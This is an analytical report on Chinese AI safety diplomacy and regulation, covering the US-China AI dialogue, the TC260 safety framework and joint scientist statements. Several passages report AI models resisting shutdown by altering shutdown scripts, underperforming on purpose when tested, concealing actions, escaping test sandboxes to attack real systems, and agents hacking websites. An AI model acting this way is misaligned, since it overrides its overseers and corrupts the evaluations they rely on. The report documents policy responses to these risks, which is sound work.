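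In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower and more precise agreement that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article on Centrum.cz, cites it as the precedent for what Xi and Trump discussed two years later. Unlike most Chinese statements on AI, it concerns a clear catastrophe and an identifiable decision. But neither side can verify that the other is complying, and neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch its missiles, so the agreement probably required little change from either.

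### The Action Plan and the Shanghai organisation

On 26 July 2025 the government published a sequel to the Initiative, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, at WAIC. The translation of Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has thirteen points, most of them about spreading AI, including computing infrastructure, data, energy, use by public services, and help for the "Global South" (developing countries). The preamble repeats Xi's phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" from three months earlier.

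The plan's tenth point is devoted to safety. It says governments should test and assess AI for risk, share information about threats, prepare for emergencies and spend more on making systems interpretable and safe. These are useful proposals, and sharing threat information is more concrete than anything in the Initiative. But the plan has no equivalent of the Initiative's sentence about keeping AI always under human control, and it mentions "controllability" only in lists of principles. It also omits the Initiative's passages on terrorists and military AI, and its attacks on exclusive groups and coercive measures. The plan is blander than the Initiative, which makes it easier for other countries to join but less informative about what the Chinese government fears.

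The Initiative had called for making AI technology publicly available under open-source terms. The plan adds a qualification, calling for security guidelines for open-source communities and for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technical resources. This implies that some resources are too sensitive to share, but the plan does not specify which.

Premier Li Qiang proposed an international body for AI cooperation on the day the plan appeared. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twelve of the signatories were Asian and ten African, and the others included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia and Belarus (Vaid 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). Beijing says the organization's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance. It may help poorer countries train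 officials and adopt common standards, probably influenced by China. It can do little about the most dangerous models while the United States is not a member, because nearly all the companies that might build them are American or Chinese.

### Talks with Washington

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. Officials were still preparing the talks when Xi spoke in Shanghai in July, and the first exchange took place in the United States in September. The Chinese commerce ministry's spokesman said on 24 September that it was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). The ministry gave no details of the discussion.

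He Lifeng and Scott Bessent are senior officials who meet regularly about tariffs, so AI gets their attention more often than it would in a separate forum. But a dispute over chips or rare earths could hold up talks on runaway AI systems.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported two results. The governments would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists the same two results but calls the technology "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's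 claim that both sides had agreed to use this name, while Xinhua's report uses "AI" throughout.

Berkowitz noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. The channel is still needed, because if agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, the victim might mistake the accident for an attack. OpenAI had by then acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, thought it unclear how either government would reassure the other.

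The most detailed Chinese ideas for the channel appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by the state-media social media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天). Citing a person involved in the negotiations, it reported that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The article said they should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour are serious loss of control, and then on which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. It named models going out of control or escaping as the cases each government would need to know about at once.

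A duty to report, with consequences for silence, would go well beyond an exchange of views, because it would oblige Beijing to tell its main rival about embarrassing failures in Chinese laboratories. A government indifferent to the danger would have little reason to accept it. But a post from a state-media account does not commit the government to anything, and this one also argued for bringing more countries into the talks, which would probably make a strict rule harder to agree on.

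Bessent had more modest expectations for the November round. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would share AI testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. He also hoped to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms-control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

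### What Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November 2026, around the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese readout also promised more cooperation on AI.

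Bessent was more specific the next day, telling the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". No written statement released after the talks includes this, according to VOA, and the Chinese account mentions no limits on military systems. Xi may well have said something similar, since it is close to his public statements on human control. But this is Bessent's description of a conversation, whereas both governments published the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons.

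His wording was also inconsistent. In one sentence, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he applied the rule to "any" military decision and then forbade AI to act autonomously in "major" military actions. Later he said only that no major operation should be launched unless a human was involved. This last version, unlike the first, would let drones pick their own targets once a commander had approved the operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. China also has a military reason to avoid a strict rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can.

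Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. United Daily News reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On the 24th, Gilad Abiri described the meeting as scheduled in the Chinese magazine Caixin, and suggested that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. No report of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December. It may still have gone ahead, because the September exchange became public in a few words at a routine trade briefing. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working.

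### Rejecting a slowdown, warning about control

Beijing had to respond to an actual proposal for restraint in mid-September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development of the most powerful models. Chinese state media immediately attacked the calls, CNA reported. The Global Times, a nationalist Party newspaper, called Anthropic's position a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China. China Daily described the three men's calls as a "coordinated play" and compared their plan to a club whose founders wrote the rules before announcing the guest list. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance.

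On Tuesday, by contrast, Guo said that as AI develops "at an incredible speed" it is more important to calibrate regulation and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He pointed to the new edition of TC260's safety framework, published the day before, and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

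Guo's answer on Tuesday was probably not a retreat, although it looks like one. It closely follows the sentence on loss of control in Xi's Shanghai speech and makes the same points about speed, calibration and prompt safeguards. The ministry's English summary of the speech in July had left that sentence out, but two months later its spokesman used it to answer foreigners who asked whether AI might kill everyone. Guo was giving what had become the standard official line, which contains no suggestion that anyone should slow down.

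Guo's remarks on the two days are also consistent. On Monday he objected to the Americans' motives and manner, and on Tuesday he accepted that AI could get out of control. Even the Global Times combined the two positions, arguing in an editorial that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The newspaper treated the danger as real, or at least as a respectable argument, and used it against the people raising it.

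The American government had also made Beijing no offer. On the same Monday, Trump dismissed the warnings as a kind of "global warming scam" and claimed that China would benefit from limits on AI. A Chinese leader who privately favoured a joint slowdown would have had nobody in Washington to negotiate one with. The episode is therefore better evidence of how Beijing reacts to American executives than of how it would treat a formal proposal with verification on both sides.

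Chinese experts close to the government took a similar view when Amodei and Altman renewed their calls to slow AI on 30 November. In Hong Kong that week, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argued that evidence and market conditions should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with interests at stake. He did want rules like those in civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

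### Influence or concern

Much of this diplomacy makes sense as a bid for influence among developing countries, which Beijing would have good reason to make even if it had no fear of runaway AI. It launched the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, promised equal rights to countries that American controls might shut out, and put the new organisation's headquarters in Shanghai. At least 22 of the organisation's 29 founding signatories are Asian or African.

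That explanation fits the warnings about control less well, because they are not concentrated in the texts that offer developing countries the most.

| Text | Main audience or partner | On human control | Duties for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun's speech, July 2023 | UN Security Council | A "stop button"; no "risks beyond human control" | None |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Belt and Road countries, then the UN | AI "always remains under human control" | None |
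| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Governments at a British summit | Unintended problems of control | None |
| Understanding with Biden, November 2024 | United States | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | A political promise, without verification |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | All countries, especially the Global South | "Controllability" as a principle | None |
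| Agreement with Trump, September 2026 | United States | Nothing in the published results | Hold talks and set up an incident channel |
| Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | United States | AI "remains under human control" | None published |

The Action Plan, which lists many forms of help for poorer countries, has the vaguest language on control. Zhang described the danger most vividly with the American delegation in the room, and Xi raised human control with Trump in person. This pattern only weakly suggests that China tailors its warnings to its audience, because officials in Africa or Latin America can read these statements too, and a reputation for responsibility is useful everywhere.

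The other explanation is that Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI and also distrust American motives. Such a government would welcome measures that don't affect the balance between the two countries, such as warnings about accidents. It would resist any that it thought might preserve America's lead, such as a slowdown agreed while American companies are ahead. Beijing has done roughly this. But the refusal alone proves little about whether Chinese leaders are concerned, since a government that only wanted to catch up would also have refused.

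The evidence for concern therefore has to come from what Beijing accepted, but the chip dispute offers a third possible motive for accepting it. Washington tightened its controls again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Talks on AI safety, run by the same officials who negotiate over trade, help keep Trump friendly while China gives up little. Concern mixed with distrust still seems the better explanation, partly because in January Xi had warned the Politburo, with no foreign audience, about technology going out of control. But this judgement rests on small clues, and the agreements with Washington support it less than their headlines suggest.

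How the two governments define an incident would be a better clue. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by CNA. If Beijing accepted a definition that covered such a case, and then reported the next one itself, it would give its rival information it could easily have withheld.

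## What regulators and security officials have written

Chinese regulators described incidents like Kimi K3's before Beijing agreed to discuss them with Washington. The standards committee TC260 has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and has treated loss of control as a nearer danger each time. In September 2026 a CAC official and the minister of state security each published a list of AI risks, and only the official's includes loss of control.

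### From a distant possibility to a present trend

TC260 published the first version of the framework on 9 September 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so might compete with humans for control. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, this was the first time China included an explicit scenario of this kind. The wording "cannot be ruled out" commits the committee to very little. The mention of self-awareness is also odd by foreign standards, since safety researchers abroad generally expect any sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals to cause trouble, whether or not it is conscious.

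In the 2025 edition, TC260 added that AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it began to seek resources and power. Such a leap would leave regulators little time to notice and correct a problem. The committee also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

The CAC then published on its website a commentary by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to China Daily, Wang called the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He said the framework protects humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability. Reuters reported that a commentary, probably the same one, refers to "AI breaking loose". The commentary is not policy, although the CAC chose to publish it.

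By 2026 the committee no longer described the danger as only a future one. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it wrote that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which can then do the same. It left open whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control, but wrote that the question calls for attention and vigilance. Both points take up a single sentence in a paragraph that is otherwise about agents, automated cyberattacks and dangers that spread from computer networks into the physical world.

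### Where the 2026 edition puts loss of control

TC260 divides AI risks into inherent risks, application risks (which arise when people use or misuse AI) and secondary risks, and it lists loss of control under all three. Xi also distinguished inherent from secondary risks in Shanghai.

The fullest description is under inherent risks, where TC260 writes that a model may break rules to complete a task, acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A box gives examples from "industry reports", which the committee does not name. A few models refused to stop when users told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Some models, trying to raise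 their test scores, broke out of isolated environments and intruded on real systems. The last example closely resembles the July 2026 attack by escaped OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Under application risks, TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate task may overstep its rules, decide on its own to attack a computer system and carry out the attack. In severe cases, the committee says, this could cause widespread incidents without warning. Under secondary risks, it lists effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and adds that AI might "even" escape human control.

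In the text, the standards committee TC260 identifies alignment as a problem, though this doesn't settle Rebecca Arcesati's doubt about whether China's leaders worry about it. The committee writes that insufficient "safety alignment" in training can leave a model that has not properly absorbed its safety rules. It also notes that users can remove or weaken the safeguards of an open model and that the developer cannot repair every copy, a difficulty Xi did not mention when he praised open source in Shanghai. But the committee is at least as critical of closed models, because outsiders cannot inspect or audit their safety rules.

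These passages are a small part of the document. Only two of the 17 inherent risks TC260 lists, unreliable safety mechanisms and unexpected behaviour, are directly about whether a model will do what its makers intend. At least five concern attackers, leaks or backdoors. In the Chinese text, application risks fill about six of the eleven or so pages on risk. Secondary risks, which include escape from human control as well as all the effects on society, fill about two.

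The list also includes risks unrelated to how AI behaves. TC260 classes foreign export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips and software, as an *inherent* safety risk of AI. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, singles out this item and notes others that American discussions of AI risk leave out, including "cognitive warfare" and illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, the committee asks for respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, which a foreign company could fail to respect even if its model were perfectly obedient.

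### What TC260 would do about it

In its principle on preventing loss of control, TC260 first says it wants to keep agents' "behaviour" from getting out of control, then repeats Xi's formulas about monitoring and early warning and about human control. More detailed instructions are in an appendix on managing agents, which takes up about nine pages, nearly a fifth of the Chinese text.

OhmyNews compares this appendix to a personnel system. Under it, an operator should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human should approve risky operations. When the operator retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and stop any remaining processes. These precautions are sensible whether an agent has been hijacked, has misunderstood its task or is pursuing a goal of its own, and safety researchers abroad recommend similar ones. They would help less against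 a model that disables its shutdown script or hides its abilities from the people who set its permissions.

TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour puts the validity of safety evaluations in doubt. Yet officials' explanations of the framework rely heavily on evaluation. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described a system of self-assessment by companies, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on the national radio website. Outside checks would catch a company that lied about its results, but they might not catch a model that behaved well only during testing.

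Another appendix sets out principles for grading risks, with five levels according to OhmyNews. The committee wants grades to depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. This seems reasonable for a medical chatbot or a delivery robot. But a very capable model still inside its developer's laboratory has no application and few users, so two of the three criteria would suggest little risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an evaluation, before commercial deployment.

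TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development "the first priority" (第一要务), but it also calls preventing risk both the starting point and the goal. In the same sentence, it calls for research into agreed norms for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). One of the five principles that follow asks for a tolerant attitude to research and for regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies may try new products under supervision and make mistakes. The same principle also asks for timely measures against risks to national security and human survival. The committee doesn't explain which aim should give way if they conflict, though the word order favours development.

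### How much the framework binds

The framework is guidance, and companies break no law by ignoring it. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that regulators could still use it to assess companies. He also thought companies that followed it would earn more trust from users (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The framework's provisions gain force when officials turn them into national standards and then into rules for particular industries. Officials can do this much more easily with a requirement to give every agent an identity than with a call for vigilance about self-improving AI. The agent rules that regulators issued in May 2026, and the compulsory agent standard they are now drafting, follow this pattern.

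Wen's account of the three editions is a useful check on the importance foreigners attach to loss of control. He said that the committee concentrated on inherent and application risks in 2024, added secondary risks such as effects on employment and ethics in 2025, and turned to agents in 2026 because AI had begun to carry out tasks by itself. Neither he nor the launch announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentioned the scenario of AI competing with humans for power. In the report on the radio website, an official from one of the CAC's technical centres said that contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the protection of personal information needed more work.

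Guo Jiakun, by contrast, cited the framework when he answered foreigners' questions about the American warnings. The people who presented it in China probably thought other parts more urgent. A sceptic would also expect the domestic and foreign presentations to differ in this way, but TC260 published the passages on deception, shutdown and self-improvement in Chinese, in a document that Chinese companies have practical reasons to read.

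### Wang Lihong on models that escape

Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, had been more direct. On 1 September 2026, at a press conference for the annual cybersecurity week, she listed five kinds of AI risk for state television. According to 钛媒体's technology news item *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), one was that a leap in models' abilities was overturning traditional ideas of security and that "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险) was emerging. The others were weaknesses that developers cannot fully remove from the technology, rapid change in how people use it, misuse that harms social order, and "technological hegemony".

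Reuters reported that she asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated computer environments for tests), get around safety boundaries and attack real production systems. This is the clearest official Chinese description of a present loss-of-control problem, partly because it doesn't depend on a future leap in intelligence. She was speaking mainly to a Chinese audience, and her warning applied to Kimi K3 as well as American models, whether or not she had that model in mind.

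But a deputy bureau head does not set the leadership's priorities, and selective reading makes the remark look more prominent than it was. The Chinese headline was that AI faces five kinds of risk, while AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the safety group Concordia AI, headlined its account "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks".

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin is far more powerful. He heads the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and protecting the Party's rule. On 13 September, the day before the launch of the 2026 framework, a magazine published by the CAC carried his essay on building a "security barrier" for AI. Chen gave six risks:

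- Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens China's "political, institutional and ideological security", in the translation of China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).
- AI makes cyberattacks easier. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking a new stage, and warned of serious danger to China's critical infrastructure.
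- Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by putting it into foreign AI products. Chen also mentioned open-source agent tools, nicknamed "lobsters", which outsiders could use to take over a device.
- Certain countries use "national security" as a pretext for blocking others' access to advanced technology.
- Opaque algorithms, bias, misuse of personal data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions strain the way the state governs society.
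- AI is changing warfare, and whoever has the better algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield.

None of the six is AI escaping human control. Chen worries that somebody will use Mythos against China and that outsiders will give the "lobsters" orders. The threat to infrastructure could still be catastrophic, since a severe enough attack on power or water systems would kill people. So the essay may express concern about catastrophic misuse, although Chen does not describe harm on that scale.

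His remedies also point towards more AI. According to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报, he wants stronger Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI security, and better monitoring and warning. He also wants faster research on chips and software, shared pools of data and more computing infrastructure. These requests make sense for someone who fears being spied on, cut off or outfought by countries with better AI, and his sixth risk is practically an argument for developing AI faster.

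The essay weakens an earlier suggestion that Chen was concerned about loss of control. In April 2025 he wrote in *Qiushi* that AI's "explosive" development called for stronger risk assessment, and he repeated the slogan about "safe, reliable, and controllable" technology. AI Safety in China took the slogan as a hint of that concern. But "controllable" has too many meanings for the slogan alone to support this reading, and loss of control is not among the six dangers Chen describes in the essay.

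The omission doesn't show that he thinks runaway AI is impossible. His ministry is responsible for catching spies, so he would naturally focus on them, and he also called for research into the potential risks of emerging technologies. But mentioning runaway AI would not have been strange in a Chinese essay on national security. In February 2025, Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, had argued in a journal managed by the People's Daily that national security agendas must include existential risks from AI.

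The three September texts divide their attention as follows.

| Text | Loss of control | Political or cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| TC260's 2026 framework | One of five principles; two of 17 inherent risks, if alignment is included; part of the two or so pages on secondary risks | At least five of 17 inherent risks; a separate category for AI's effect on cybersecurity |
| Wang Lihong, 1 September | One of five risks | None separately, although her loss-of-control examples include cyberattacks |
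| Chen Yixin, 13 September | None of six risks | Three of six: regime security, cyberattacks, and spying and data leaks |

Counting headings is a crude measure, and deciding what counts as loss of control takes some judgement. Still, Chen's headings support Alex Colville's claim that political security comes first, but the standards committee's fit it much less well.

### Whether they mean what foreign researchers mean

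Safety researchers abroad don't have one agreed definition of loss of control either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares uses of the term in AI research with its use in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, then proposes its own scheme. Apollo Research, their employer, summarises the scheme as three degrees of loss of control: "Deviation", "Bounded" and "Strict". Judging by the names, the scale runs from a system that strays from what people intended to one they can no longer control.

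The framework's passages on loss of control cover much of this range. The models in TC260's box, which resisted shutdown or concealed their abilities, are near the mild end. The machine competing with humanity for power, in the 2024 and 2025 editions, is at the extreme. TC260 would have no reason to write about shutdown scripts if it used "loss of control" only as a euphemism for uncensored content. Chinese regulators and foreign researchers are describing the same thing here. Wang Lihong's sandbox escapes also belong in this category, but Chen's essay is about other dangers.

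TC260's 2026 framework also uses the word 失控 (loss of control) for a single robot in a warehouse or a driverless vehicle fleet that goes wrong and disrupts the rest. An engineer would recognise that as a safety problem without having any view on superintelligence. The same is true of many of the agent risks. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a Chinese report on agents that dealt mostly with data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems. The newsletter found only a few measures in it, such as limits on autonomy, that suggested some concern about human control.

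A larger difference is over how hard alignment is. Many foreign researchers who fear loss of control think that nobody yet knows how to align a system much more capable than people, and some therefore want to slow development. TC260 treats weak alignment as one defect among many, to be managed with testing, monitoring and emergency plans while development continues. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". That seems right for regulators, but the difference in priorities is large.

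It is also possible that Beijing has not settled the question. In May 2026, a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety was much higher on the government's agenda than before, but that officials "haven't made up their mind". The 2026 framework fits that description, since TC260 asks in it whether AI will escape human control but does not answer.

It will matter in the talks with Washington whose list of incidents the Chinese negotiators use. A Chinese model that broke out of its test environment and attacked a foreign company would count as a serious incident under both Wang's and TC260's lists. The incidents worth reporting under Chen's list would mostly be American actions against China.

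## Joint statements signed by Chinese scientists

Chinese scientists had already signed three statements with foreign colleagues, the third on 8 September 2024, when TC260 first wrote about a similar danger, AI that copies itself and seeks power, the next day. The signatories go further than any Chinese official has in public, describing AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence and asking governments to ban some kinds of system. But the statements commit only the people who signed them, and the organisers chose whom to invite.

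### How the dialogues work

Most of these statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. According to FAR.AI Staff's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the four professors wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and help prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

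The research non-profit FAR.AI ran the first meeting together with Russell's group at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. Another non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, has since taken over and works with local partners at each meeting. In Shanghai these were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

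The series began at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) records. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024) instead places the first meeting at Bletchley Park, where Britain held its AI summit in November 2023. The organisers released their statement on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, which may explain the confusion.

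The participants write each statement at the meeting. In Beijing they discussed technical work and possible regulation on the first day, agreed on a text, and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. In Venice they spent the first half of the event on the text before former heads of state and other policy experts joined them. The organisers reported that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name the officials or say which proposals they were enthusiastic about.

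A consensus text contains only what every signatory will accept, and the Venice recommendations show one sign of bargaining. In the version printed by Gardels, whose institute hosted the meeting, independent funds for safety research should grow to a third of all spending on AI research and development. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the funds should reach only "a significant fraction". Gardels probably had an earlier draft, in which case somebody objected to the number, though it is not known who.

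### What the five statements ask for

| Meeting | Risk claimed | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | AI may threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades; future systems may escape human control altogether | Compulsory registration of powerful models, including open-source copies; independent audits; shutdown of any system that crosses a red line; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
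| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes | Bans on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all humanity | Emergency agreements between states; proof of safety before release; research on ways to verify developers' and states' claims |
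| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Some existing systems already show an ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems that are safe by design |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Within a year, people with few resources will have some of the cyberattack abilities of states; biological misuse will follow | Testing before release, with delays where needed; identity checks for users of the most dangerous models; compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

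The first statement is in some ways the most demanding. Its signatories wanted developers to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross defined red lines. If a system crossed one, its owner would have to immediately shut down the system and every copy of it.

The Chinese version of the October 2023 statement is at least as strong as the English, so the scientists were not softening the warning for readers in China. In English the signatories "believe AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese sentence uses 将, so a literal translation is that AI *will* pose such a risk. In Xi's Shanghai speech, by contrast, the Chinese was milder than the English.

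In Beijing the participants decided what the red lines should be. One, as quoted by Silicon UK, was that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". On its website IDAIS summarises the proposal more bluntly, as a ban on systems that can autonomously replicate or improve. The longer wording could allow a company to use its models to help write their successors while researchers supervise. Whether the company had crossed the line would then depend on how much of that work its researchers reviewed before approving it. The difference between the two wordings matters more now that TC260 has written that AI already shows a trend of recursive self-improvement.

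The Venice statement is about enforcement. A developer would test a new model against "early-warning thresholds", capability levels that suggest a model is near a red line. Limited testing would be enough for a model below the thresholds, but for one above them the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community. The state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. States would eventually check one another through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. An international body could punish a country that ignored the standards, for instance by limiting its access to markets.

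The Chinese government has not endorsed anything like this, and the consensus rule in its Global AI Governance Initiative would let any government block a penalty against itself. The Chinese signatories in Venice therefore accepted a stronger international authority than their government had proposed.

The signatories of the earlier statements described deception and escape mostly as future dangers. In Shanghai they wrote about "some AI systems today", a change that Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) took as a sign of greater urgency. The heading of the Chinese text explicitly calls for the "alignment and human control" (对齐与人类控制) of advanced systems, whereas analysts can disagree about whether Xi means alignment when he talks about control.

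The London statement shifted the focus to AI-enabled attacks by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. It mentions loss of control only in the closing paragraph, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead", according to the Chinese and English text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate the response. Governments that distrust each other may find it easier to agree on the threat from terrorists than on the risks from their own companies' models.

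The London signatories also wrote that nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds for delaying such releases, through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and asked developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open models. These limits would inconvenience Chinese companies more than most, because they publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Yao's and Zhang's signatures are therefore somewhat stronger evidence that they take the risk seriously than signatures on a general warning would be.

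The English version of the London text gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation gives them as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a translation error.

### Who signed

IDAIS lists 25 people at Chinese institutions or with public careers in China as signatories of its first four statements. The job titles below are those the organisers gave at the time, except Fu Ying's. For the London statement, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang as signatories.

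| Name | Post | Signed at |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (姚期智) | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | All five |
| Ya-Qin Zhang (张亚勤) | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai, London (the organisers' lists differ on Venice) |
| Xue Lan (薛澜) | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua; director of its Institute for AI International Governance | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
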